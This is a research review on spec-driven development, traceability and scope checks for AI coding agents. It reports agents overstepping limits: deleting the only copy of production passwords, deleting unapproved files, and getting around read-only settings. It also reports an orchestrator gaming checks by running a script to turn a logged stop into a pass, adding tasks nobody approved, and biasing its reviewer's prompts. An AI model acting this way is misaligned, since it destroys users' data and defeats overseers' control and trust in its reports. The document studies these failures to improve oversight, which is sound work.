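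| Specification files | Median words | Implementation detail fills a section or more | Only one recorded commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSpec, lasting descriptions | 527 | 75% | 47% |
| OpenSpec, open changes | 334 | 55% | 84% |
| OpenSpec, archived changes | 292 | 40% | 95% |
| Spec Kit | 1,286 | 88% | 74% |
| Kiro | 877 | 75% | 74% |

Overall, 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit, but that doesn't show they are out of date. Archived changes aren't meant to be revised, and the commit counts miss edits made before a file moved, which happens to every change that OpenSpec archives. The lasting descriptions are a better guide to upkeep, and a little over half of them have been revised at least once. The Kiro figures come from only 13 repositories.

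The interviews suggest that many users also don't review specifications as prescribed. Kiro's standard workflow includes an approval step between phases, but most tool users read specifications only partially or had other agents review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of the files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specifications. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but an auditor usually won't find evidence of that in the repository.

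Developers also skip the process for much of their work. An estimated 82.0% of specifications describe new features. Many practitioners prompted the agent directly to fix bugs or make small changes, and one said of urgent production fixes that "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". Such a fix has no requirement in the specification, so it looks like overreach to a reviewer who traces the code back to the requirements without seeing the prompt.

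A specification can also go out of date, which Agarwal and colleagues distinguish from an agent's failure to follow it. If a specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes and the agent implements 60, the agent has departed from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 but leaves 30 in the text, the specification is out of date. A check would report the same mismatch in both cases, so someone would have to consult the history or the people involved to know whether to correct the code or the specification.

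### Why mixing intent and implementation weakens the trace

*Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) explains that, under the requirements engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, a requirement should avoid implementation details. For backward tracing, the main danger of including them is that nearly any change can then be traced to some requirement.

Suppose the agent's draft specification for the export task also contains the lines "rename the CSV helper for clarity" and "retry failed uploads", and the developer skims the draft and approves it. H6 and H8 now have matching text, so scope precision rises from 62.5% to 87.5% by hunk and from 57% to 99% by line, even though the code is exactly the same. A vaguer line, such as "keep the code modular and robust", could justify both changes and many others.

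This is a realistic risk because nearly all the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had agents draft their specifications. An agent that drafts the specification can write the justification for an addition before it writes the addition.

The forward trace also becomes less reliable. If a later refactoring renames a class without changing anything users see, a specification that names the old class will appear unmet.

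Some technical detail states what the user needs, so it shouldn't all be removed. For example, the date format in the CSV file is a requirement if other programs depend on it. Developers also told Agarwal and colleagues that they include internal interfaces and business rules because the agent can't infer them. Recording where each line came from is safer than removing the detail. Aviation projects already require a reason for each derived requirement, and a software team could similarly mark which lines express the user's request and which the agent added. A change that traces only to the agent's additions would still need the developer's approval.

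### Do better specifications go with better software?

Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specifications, plans and tasks of 114 open-source repositories on ten qualities. Seven came directly from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, including whether a requirement has one clear meaning and can be verified. They adapted the other three to cover dependencies, planning information and the separation of intent from implementation. Each quality earned up to three points, for a maximum of 30.

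| Median for each group | 18 points or fewer | 23 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 12.5 |
| Code complexity per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 137.2 |
| Bugs found by code analysis per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.235 |

The difference in bugs per 1,000 lines was not statistically significant. Across all the repositories, higher specification scores were weakly associated with a smaller share of bug-fixing commits (rank correlation −0.21). Projects with more contributors may also have more time to write good specifications, so the study doesn't show that the specifications improved the code. The researchers identified bug fixes by how commit messages began, so that measure depends on how each team writes its messages.

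The scores cover only the documents, not whether the code satisfies them, but Claudino and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners about tracing. Thirteen agreed that requirements should have stable, unique identifiers, and one used requirement numbers to check that the specifications had addressed every product requirement. Four disagreed with linking requirements to the implementation, including one who said that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

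### Clearer intent or heavy documentation?

Supporters of spec-driven workflows argue that agents go wrong mainly because developers tell them too little. In their launch announcement on Y Combinator, OpenSpec's makers call underspecification the bottleneck. Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found agents more reliable with specifications, though they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models.

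Some also found that reading the agent's draft helped them work out what they wanted, which a trace can't do. The developer who asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling might have noticed the misunderstanding in a draft, before the agent built anything.

Critics say spec-driven workflows bring back the heavy documentation that many software teams had abandoned. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit generated so many repetitive files that she said she would rather review code. One Reddit user complained that using a framework for small changes "produces too much overhead and documentation". Even Fission AI, which promotes writing specifications first, describes Spec Kit as heavyweight.

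Agents have made specifications much easier to write, but people still have to read them. For a task as small as the JSON export, four numbered requirements in the prompt would allow the same tracing as a full set of specification files. A longer specification is more useful when several people have to agree on a feature, or when the work will continue after the chat has ended.

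## Do written specifications and scope checks keep agents to the task?

A written specification gives a reviewer something to trace the agent's work against. It may also prevent some overreach, because agents seem to stay closer to a request when its limits are written down. They still break many of those limits, and the usual check afterwards, a list of changed files, misses unrequested changes inside files the agent is allowed to edit.

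### Stating the scope in the prompt

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks that offered a chance to do more than the user had authorized. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing temporary files, project notes and `.env.old`, the only copy of a production system's passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything. The researchers counted an action as overeager if the user hadn't authorized it and it either changed something or read a sensitive file.

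Seventy-six of these scenarios had two versions, identical except that one included a block of text stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 went beyond the request in none of the scenarios with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. Two other models showed the same pattern.

| Model in Claude Code | 76 paired scenarios: scope stated | 76 paired scenarios: scope not stated | 500 scenarios: scope stated | 500 scenarios: scope not stated |
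|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | not reported | not reported |

By stating the scope, a developer can rule out unwanted changes without having to foresee each one. In the export task, the instruction "change only the export command, its help text and its tests" would rule out the retry loop for uploads.

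The same result shows how a benchmark can overstate an agent's ability to stay within scope. GLM-4.6 would have had a perfect score if every prompt had included the block. But users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent usually has to work out the limits itself. A benchmark that states the limits tests only whether the agent obeys them, which is easier.

The effect may be much smaller than 17 points. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and treat the result as an upper bound. In a larger set of 500, where they also varied the wording, the files and the temptations, stating the scope lowered the rate by only about three points, which could be due to chance. When they reran the 76 scenarios on MiniMax-M2.7 without a stated scope and with a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. The automatic judge was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 50 runs, human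 labelers agreed with it on 19 of the 25 it had flagged.

Agents sometimes exceed their scope even when it is stated explicitly. In one such scenario, an agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company had to keep for compliance. A follow-up by the same group, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of benign tasks over 10,000 runs, but its scenarios were designed to provoke that behavior, so the figure isn't an estimate for everyday work.

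### How often agents follow stated limits

It is still worth measuring whether agents obey a list of conditions, because developers do write such lists. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) took 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues and added conditions that a developer might set, such as reproducing the bug before fixing it or keeping the diff under 50 lines. The benchmark's term for these is "constraints", though many require the agent to do something rather than leave something alone. Programs and a language model checked each condition against the diff and the log of the run.

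The best of 19 combinations of model and coding tool, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the 2,836 individual conditions but passed every checklist item in only 19.0% of the tasks.

The second figure sounds worse than it is because the strict test requires an agent to meet every condition. Each task had about eight conditions, so an agent that met each one 70% of the time, independently, would meet all eight in only about 6% of tasks. The test also counts a detail missing from the final report as heavily as a broken public interface. If the user ranks two conflicting conditions and the agent correctly gives up the less important one, the agent still fails.

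The result shows that a passing test suite is weak evidence that the agent met the other conditions. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of the tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks the code worked but the agent failed some item on the checklist.

Conditions on the scope of the change were among the easier to meet. Seven models, each tested in two tools, met 66.6% of them on average, compared with 41.0% of conditions on reporting. As with scope precision, an agent can score well on these by changing very little. A language model sorted the failures by apparent cause, and the most common cause for scope conditions was that the agent had given the limit too low a priority rather than failed to notice it. That is only an inference from the records, but if it is right, repeating the limit in the prompt may not be enough.

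### Nine features with approval gates and file checks

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studied a workflow for Claude Code that combines written limits with checks during the work. Like the tools described in the previous section, it goes from a specification to a plan to a task list. A reviewing agent checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and the user must then approve the document before the next stage can begin.

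After the user approves the tasks, a main agent, called the orchestrator, hands each one to a new executor agent. The executor receives only that task and a list of the files it may change. At the start of each round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's output folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new inventory and looks for changes to files that no task in the round has declared so far. If it finds any, it must stop the round and may not undo the changes on its own.

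The study covers nine features in seven projects, including a numerical solver in Fortran, a video-analysis program, two technical books and the paper itself. The agents finished 288 of the 581 planned tasks. The orchestrator recorded undeclared changes in 11 of its 247 checks.

| Origin of the undeclared change | Checks | Rounds stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud-sync program altered or created files | 6 | 3 |
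| The orchestrator changed files outside any task, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| A verification command rebuilt files that its task hadn't listed | 1 | 0 |
| An executor ran a syntax check on its own initiative and left cache files behind | 1 | 1 |

Most of these changes came from the authors' requests or from other software on the computer. Only one came from an executor doing something it wasn't asked to do, and it was harmless.

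The rules required a stop in all 11 cases, but the check stopped the round in only four. In two others, the round stopped because a task had failed its own verification. In three more, the orchestrator wrote down a reason and carried on. In another, it deleted the sync program's files without asking, and the round then paused.

In the remaining case, the most worrying one, the orchestrator logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict stayed in the log, but the work continued. The next check came four minutes later, with no message from the authors in between.

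The true number of undeclared changes is higher than 11. The orchestrator recorded some as clean, and at least three times it took a new starting inventory that already included changes made outside the tasks. Abdo and Brom give examples but no total, because deciding what counts would take more than one person's judgment.

An approval gate also failed in one of the book projects. The orchestrator asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took their unclear reply as permission to replace the figures and added four tasks to the list they had already approved. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors within two minutes without asking the authors, who later had the replacement reversed.

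### What the reviewing agent found

The reviewing agent mostly reviewed documents, before any code existed. The 111 surviving reports come from four of the projects and cover 20 documents. They contain 508 findings, 75 of them serious enough to block the next stage. First reviews found a blocking problem in 15 of the 20 documents, including every specification and every task list.

The most common blocking problems were technical claims with no supporting evidence, acceptance criteria that depended on opinion, and verification steps that nobody could run as written. Others were the kind of gap that a forward trace is meant to find. The reviewing agent cited a decision that the specification didn't cover eight times, and it cited a criterion in the specification that had no step in the plan three times.

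Nobody checked how many of the 508 findings were real defects. The agent's instructions describe "no defect found" as the usual answer, but it gave that answer in only five reports. The agent also didn't always judge independently, because in 39 of the 81 recorded prompts the orchestrator had added its own text, such as a claim that it had fixed the earlier problems.

The reviews used at least 11.7 million tokens. In the three projects for which at least some of the main agent's transcripts survive, the reviewing agent used about three quarters of its tokens on repeat reviews that the workflow doesn't call for. Thirty of these repeat reviews followed a report that listed no blocking problem, and six of the thirty found one. The document had changed between reviews, so it isn't clear whether the earlier review missed those problems or the revision introduced them.

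The study can't show that the workflow prevents overreach. It had no comparison group working without the gates or the file lists, so the executors might have kept to their files anyway. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow and ran every project themselves. Claude Code did much of the analysis, using logs it had written, and the projects didn't save enough inventories for anyone to repeat the individual checks.

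### Changes inside a permitted file

Another reason for caution is that once a task declares a file, the check passes any change to that file. In the export task, the check would catch H8 because no task would declare the upload code. But if the CSV and JSON code were in the same file, it would miss H7, the date format change that breaks the developer's constraint.

Something similar seems to have happened in one of Abdo and Brom's projects. An executor refactored code that nobody had asked it to change and said so in its report. The check recorded only one undeclared change by an executor, the cache files, so the refactoring was probably in a file declared for its task.

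The check also accumulates declared files over a round. If the first task declares `export.py`, an executor working on the tenth task can edit that file unnoticed, even if the tenth task has nothing to do with exports. The check also did not flag an edit that the authors themselves made online during a round, because a running task had declared the same chapter.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents changed things they should have left alone. Agents were asked to complete a function from a real project after its body had been removed and its written description kept. Across ten combinations of agent and model, the agents modified unrelated files in at most 3.2% of runs. They altered the function's description in 2% to 59% of runs, and other code or imports that they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the description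 in 59% of runs but changed unrelated files in only 0.5%, so a check for changes to unrelated files would have passed nearly all of its work.

These rates show that staying within the permitted files is weak evidence that an agent made only the requested changes. They don't measure how often agents do damage inside those files, because an altered description is usually minor. To find unrequested changes there, a reviewer has to trace each hunk to a requirement, or revert each block of changes and see whether any tests fail.

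### Requested rules and enforced rules

The orchestrator in Abdo and Brom's study could ignore the stop rule because the rule was only text in its instructions. Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts coding frameworks by how they get an agent to comply:

- **Persuasion.** The framework gives the agent written rules, which it may ignore.
- **Front-loaded structure.** The framework puts its effort into a good specification and plan, then largely trusts the agent to build from them. Hartman puts Spec Kit in this group.
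- **Controls the agent can't edit.** Ordinary software decides which step comes next, a person approves each stage, and the agent can't alter the tests that judge its code.

Consort, Hartman's own framework, uses controls of the last kind. It stores a digital fingerprint of the approved specification and test list, so an agent can't rewrite the specification to match what it built without detection. A test counts as passed only when the test program has run against a temporary copy of a real database.

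Almost all of the controls in Abdo and Brom's workflow depend on the agents following instructions. The exception is that Claude Code gives the reviewing agent only tools that read files, so that agent can't edit the documents it reviews. The file check, by contrast, relied on the orchestrator to run it, judge the result and write the log.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement makes a difference. Abdo and Brom cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which agents working in repeated cycles exceeded the cycle limit when only the prompt set it. One agent reached 67 cycles against a limit of 30. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. They attribute the difference to OpenHands stopping to ask the user, though the two products also give the model different standing instructions.

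A control works only if the agent cannot change or override it. Lim and Neo found that agents sometimes got around a file's read-only setting, and that a written ban in the project's instruction file stopped two of the three models from doing so, but not the third, Kimi K3.

Hartman presents the claim that enforcement produces better code as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Consort's main controls protect the tests and the specification but don't check the scope of the diff. An unrequested retry loop that breaks no test could pass all of them unless the person approving the work noticed it.

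How far software can enforce a scope condition depends on how the developer expresses the condition. Of the 518 scope conditions in the ANCHOR benchmark, 231 limit the directories, the files, or the number of files or lines that an agent may change. A program can check these exactly. Another 158 are more like "fix this bug only", which requires someone to judge each change. The benchmark's results don't show whether agents follow one kind better than the other.

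Abdo and Brom suggest, but haven't tested, moving their check into software. A program would compare the contents of files instead of their modification times, which would remove some false alarms caused by the sync program. It would also save an inventory after every block and impose a stop that the agent couldn't override. Users would need a proper way to approve extra work during a round, since Abdo and Brom had asked for several of the undeclared changes themselves.

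In the export task, such a program could reject H8 because the upload file isn't on the list. A test that compares the old and new CSV output could reject H7. A person would still have to decide whether renaming the helper function in H6 belongs in the change.

### When the written instruction is out of date

All of these checks depend on the written instructions being right. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when they aren't. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code followed different conventions. For example, the file might require `print` for messages when every module had moved to Python's logging system. They then asked two agents to add a feature to each project, without mentioning conventions.

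The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. According to Xu and Wu, this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page or a file can't take control of an agent.

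Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Sol, went further and rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 existing lines. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, the agent replaced a named list of columns with plain text values, as the file specified, and the tests could no longer find the list.

A backward trace could easily approve this rewrite, because the change links to a written rule in a file that the project tells agents to obey and so isn't an orphan. But the user had asked only for a new feature, and the rule described how the code used to look. Before accepting an instruction file as justification, a reviewer should check that the rule is current and that it applies to existing code as well as new code. Many of these files are rarely updated. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in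 which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after the first commit.

One remedy tested was to add a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when the code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With that sentence added, the share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

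In all of these projects, however, the file was the outdated source. If a team writes down a new convention before converting the old code, the same sentence would probably lead agents to keep using the old convention. The reports of inconsistencies would still let the team decide whether to correct the file or the code.

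## What does tracing cost, and when is it worth paying for?

People can write trace links quickly, but it takes more work later to update them, check the ones that software proposes and decide what to do about each orphan change. In a controlled experiment, developers with trace links solved maintenance tasks faster and more accurately, but the experiment didn't test whether tracing catches an agent's scope errors. For now, the decision to trace depends mostly on how much damage an uncaught error could do.

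### Writing links and keeping them current

*Effort and Quality of Recovering Requirements-to-Code Traces* (Grünbacher, Graf and Egyed, 2010) describes two experiments in which 100 people linked the requirements of two open-source programs to the code. One experiment used classes, and the other used the individual methods inside them. The participants' links were compared with links provided by key developers of both programs. Participants could trace even a large class within minutes. Complex classes took slightly longer but were no harder to trace. More effort didn't lead to better links, so giving a reviewer extra time for the same links may not help much.

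The cost also depends on how detailed the links are. *Determining the cost-quality trade-off for automated software traceability* (Egyed, Biffl and colleagues, 2005) points out that the major standards require links but don't specify their level of detail, which strongly affects both cost and quality. *Value-Based Requirements Traceability* (Egyed, Grünbacher and colleagues, 2007) concludes from three case studies that a trace needs broad coverage but can tolerate imprecision. It recommends making rough links quickly and refining only the ones that matter most.

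A reviewer of an agent's diff could do the same by linking every hunk to a requirement, then checking line by line only the hunks near a constraint. In the export task, that means the CSV code. With only a rough link there, the reviewer could miss the one-line date change in H7.

Links also gradually go out of date as the software changes, according to Rempel (2016) in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*. Rempel cites an analysis of the links that medical device makers submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Almost all the submissions had serious faults, such as missing or redundant links, even though the agency had published guidance and the companies needed its approval.

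A trace made to approve a single diff avoids most of this upkeep. The reviewer uses it before merging and can then file it with the pull request. The team has to maintain the links only if it wants to rely on them in later work.

### Checking proposed links and resolving orphans

When software proposes the links, a person has to accept or reject each one and then search for those it missed. Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith, in *Towards a Model of Analyst Effort for Traceability Research*, estimate the total effort with a formula:

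- Effort = links read + α × true links still missing × share of pairs not yet examined

One unit of effort is the effort of judging one proposed link, and finding a missing link takes α units. Under this model, reading the list of proposed links is worthwhile as long as more than 1/α of them are true. If α is 10, the analyst should keep reading while more than one link in ten is true.

The order of the list matters too. In one of the paper's invented examples, a tool proposes 225 links for a system with 50 true ones. The top 50 proposals include 25 true links, the next 130 are all false, and the last 45 include 20 true links. If α is 5, stopping after the top 50 costs 174 units, compared with 249 for reading the whole list. If α is 10, reading the whole list costs 273 units, compared with 298 for stopping after the top 50.

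Under the same formula, a more accurate tool can take more effort to use. Suppose 500 of 20,000 possible pairs are true links. One tool proposes 5,000 links, of which 200 are true, and another proposes 6,000, of which 300 are true. The second has higher precision and recall, but it takes less total effort only if α is above about 12.

These are simulations, and α varies with the task and the person. The choice of tool hardly matters for a single diff. The export task, for example, has only 32 pairs of requirement and hunk, and a person could read them all. Dekhtyar, Hayes and Smith note that people may be as accurate as a tool on small problems, and possibly faster.

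The time needed to resolve orphans is harder to estimate, because each one may need a discussion, as it does on NASA projects. Missed links add to that time by making more hunks look like orphans. If a diff has 40 hunks, four of them real orphans, and the software fails to link eight others, someone has to check 12 hunks instead of four. At five minutes each, that takes an hour instead of 20 minutes.

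### How people change the links they check

The effort formula assumes that the analyst judges every link correctly. In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar and colleagues tested this assumption with 84 students at two universities. Each student had about an hour to correct a set of proposed links between the 32 requirements and 17 tests of a small program that formats Java code. The researchers knew the 23 true links and had chosen the accuracy of each set in advance.

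This table groups the students by whether the precision and recall of their starting set were above or below 50%. The changes are in percentage points.

| Starting set | Students | Change in precision | Change in recall | Final precision | Final recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | +38.1 | +33.8 | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | +21.0 | −11.1 | 52.9% | 60.9% |
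| High precision, low recall | 14 | −14.5 | +23.8 | 61.0% | 52.7% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | −2.5 | −7.4 | 73.0% | 64.3% |

The students greatly improved the worst starting sets and made the best ones slightly worse, but none recovered the true trace. The accuracy of the starting set had no significant effect on final recall, so a better tool didn't lead to a more complete trace. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010) had already reported that the first 33 students' final sets converged on the same region of precision and recall, regardless of the starting set.

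A poor set has more room to improve, which explains part of the pattern but not why people deleted true links. The 14 students who said they had checked all or nearly all of the proposed links did worst, lowering recall by an average of 24 points. Most of them had started with fairly high recall, and they rejected many correct links. Experience with tracing or software engineering made no significant difference.

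The students earned extra credit that didn't depend on accuracy, and the study used only one small program, so professionals checking their own project may do better. Still, anyone checking a trace of an agent's work could also delete correct links, which causes the same false alarms as links the software misses. Asking reviewers for a written reason before they delete a link might prevent some of these mistakes. A second reader might also help, because every true link was found by at least one student.

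### What the benefit studies measured

*Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (Mäder and Egyed, 2015) provides the best evidence that links are useful. In the study, 71 people redid real maintenance tasks from two projects, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With links, people worked 24% faster on average and gave 50% more correct solutions. According to itemis, a software company, the participants solved 461 tasks on GanttProject, a scheduling program, and iTrust, the health-care system also used in tests of link recovery.

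The participants received the links ready-made, so the 24% time saving doesn't account for the time needed to write or update them. Suppose a task takes an hour without links, and the links for that part of the code take three hours to write. The links then save about 14 minutes per task, so it takes 13 tasks to recover the time spent writing them. The additional correct solutions could make the links worthwhile sooner if mistakes are expensive.

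Participants also sketched their solutions on paper, which kept differences in programming skill from affecting the results but meant that nobody ran the solutions. More important for checking agents' work, the links helped people find the code they needed to change. An agent can search a repository quickly by itself, and a reviewer looking for unrequested work has a different task, so the experiment doesn't show how many scope errors a trace would reveal.

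Rempel and Mäder (2017), in *Preventing Defects*, found that components of finished software had fewer defects when the project's trace links were more complete. Teams that record their links carefully may also test and review carefully, and those habits could explain some or all of this correlation.

### Why some organizations trace and others don't

*Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice* (Ramesh, 1998) reports on focus groups in 26 organizations, which it sorts into two types. The nine "low-end" users typically had systems with about 1,000 requirements and traced them because a sponsor or a standard required it. The 17 "high-end" users typically had about 10,000 requirements and five to ten years of experience with tracing, and saw tracing as part of building a good system.

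Low-end users considered tracing an expensive overhead. They left it until the end of the project, often gave it to outside contractors and cut it when money ran short. One participant said, "If nobody pays you to document and trace, then you don't do it." Their traceability matrices were out of date by the time they delivered them, so their managers saw little benefit. High-end users had developers record links during the work, as a by-product of it where possible.

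Ramesh also found that the person who records a link often isn't the one who later uses it. Some developers feared for their jobs if they documented what they knew, and high-end users thought it wrong to judge individuals by their traces. The fear of losing a job doesn't apply to agents, but the developer who merges an agent's change still spends time on tracing, while much of the benefit goes to whoever maintains the code later.

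Organizations can also manage with very few links. For *When Traceability Goes Awry*, Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson (2022) worked with a large telecommunications company to find out why its testing effort didn't match the quality of its products in use. They needed to know which tests covered which requirements, but the company had no links between the two.

The researchers tried to reconstruct the links between requirements and tests through the issue reports. The company had recorded which requirement each report concerned, so linking each report to a commit, and that commit to a test, would have completed the chain. But only about 10% of the reports named a commit. The researchers also searched the commit messages, which had a field for the issue number, and again found few links. In most of the 50 messages they read at random, automatic tools had filled in the field or developers had used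 it to track code cleanups, so the study had to stop.

Meanwhile the company, with thousands of developers and millions of lines of code, kept delivering software and satisfying its customers. Its staff could do their daily work with links among requirements and between requirements and issue reports. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the research literature may have overstated the need for tracing, and they knew of no evidence from industry that success depends on it.

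The missing links still left the company unable to find out where its testing was weak. The company also relied on teams knowing their own parts of the system, and a team may not know code that an agent wrote last week. Fucci and colleagues recommend choosing which links to keep, giving priority to links from requirements to tests, and adding missing links to the team's backlog.

### A break-even rule

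A team can compare the cost of a trace with the loss it is likely to prevent:

- Trace if cost < chance of a scope error × share of errors that tracing catches × loss from an uncaught error

The work of tracing includes writing links, checking them, and resolving orphans. The estimated chance of an error should count only errors that the tests and ordinary review would miss, because tracing adds nothing when another check would catch the error.

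All the figures in this table are invented. They assume that a developer's time costs $90 an hour.

| | Throwaway script | Change to a payment system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to trace | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
| Cost of tracing | $15 | $180 |
| Chance of a scope error | 30% | 10% |
| Share that tracing catches | 60% | 60% |
| Loss from an uncaught error | $30 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | $5.40 | $1,200 |
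| Worth tracing? | No | Yes |

The script is three times as likely to contain a scope error, but the developer can fix it and run it again. Tracing the script would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about $83. The payment change would be worth tracing even if the chance of an error were as low as 1.5%.

Published rates are a poor guide to the chance of an error. Tang and colleagues counted only episodes in which a developer objected, and many of the benchmarks in earlier sections were designed to provoke mistakes. A team can better estimate its own rate by fully tracing a random sample of its finished tasks. If five of 50 tasks contain an error that the other checks missed, the estimate is 10%, though the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. With the other figures for the payment system, tracing is worth its cost anywhere in that range. To estimate the share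 of errors that tracing catches, the team could add known scope errors to some diffs and count how many its reviewers find.

Underreach and overreach may need separate estimates. A user who asked for JSON export will quickly notice if it's missing, but may not notice an unrequested retry loop until it uploads a file twice. In that case the backward trace prevents more loss than the forward trace. The reverse is true of the missing exit code, which nobody would notice until a nightly export failed silently.

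### When a model drafts the trace and a person checks it

A language model can draft a matrix in minutes, which removes most of the work of recording links but not the work of reading the request and the diff. If the two hours for the payment change consist of 90 minutes of reading and 30 minutes of recording links, a draft saves at most a quarter of the time for a reviewer who still reads everything. Running the model also costs money, as the reviewing agent's token use in Abdo and Brom's study showed.

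The larger saving comes from skipping the parts that the draft marks as justified, but errors can get through there. Suppose a reviewer with a draft spends 90 minutes instead of 120 but trusts some false links, so the trace catches 45% of scope errors instead of 60%. On the payment change, this saves $45 of the reviewer's time but gives up $300 of expected protection. The draft would be worth using on a change with an expected loss (the chance of an error times its cost) below $300.

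Little is known about how much reviewers trust such drafts. The student experiments suggest that people given a good list may remove correct links, while Agarwal and colleagues' interviews about agent-written specifications give more reason to think that people don't read closely. Reviewers could easily skim a long table of links too.

Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, which makes each hour of a reviewer's time more valuable. If ten changes are waiting, spending two hours tracing one delays the other nine. When valuing that time, a team should count what the reviewer would otherwise have caught or merged, as well as the reviewer's salary. It may do better to trace the two riskiest changes in full than to skim all ten.

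### Tracing everything or only part of the work

High-end users in Ramesh's study often traced only mission-critical requirements in detail, to keep the cost in proportion to the benefit. NASA allows small projects to do much the same. For a payment system, a team might fully trace the requirements for amounts, refunds and account access, but not those for the wording of a settings page.

As with NASA's version, this makes unrequested code harder to spot. A low-effort remedy is to sort the remaining hunks into "requested" and "not requested" without linking each to a particular requirement. This gives the broad, imprecise coverage that Egyed and Grünbacher's case studies supported, and an unrequested retry loop would still stand out.

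A model could also draft the links, leaving the reviewer to read only the orphans. With an accurate draft of the export task, the reviewer would go straight to H6, H7 and H8. The reviewer should also check every requirement with no linked change, which would catch the missing exit code. This takes little effort, but it depends entirely on the draft, because a false link could hide both an orphan and an unmet requirement.

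Each option suits a different level of risk. The next table returns to the payment change, with invented figures for the cost of each kind of trace and the errors it catches. Expected loss is the chance of a scope error times the loss it would cause.

| Approach | Time | Cost | Share of expected loss prevented | Best choice when the expected loss is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | None | $0 | 0% | Below $120 |
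| Orphans and empty rows only | 20 minutes | $30 | 25% | $120 to $200 |
| Risky requirements only | 40 minutes | $60 | 40% | $200 to $600 |
| Full trace | 2 hours | $180 | 60% | Above $600 |

The payment change's expected loss of $2,000 justifies a full trace. The extra cost of moving from one approach to the next matters more than the total. At an expected loss of $400, a full trace would cost $180 and prevent $240 of loss, but tracing only the risky requirements would leave the team $40 better off than a full trace.

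A team that traces selectively can check its choice by fully tracing a few of the changes it would normally skip. If those changes contain serious errors, either the team has misjudged which requirements are risky or the model is drafting too many false links.
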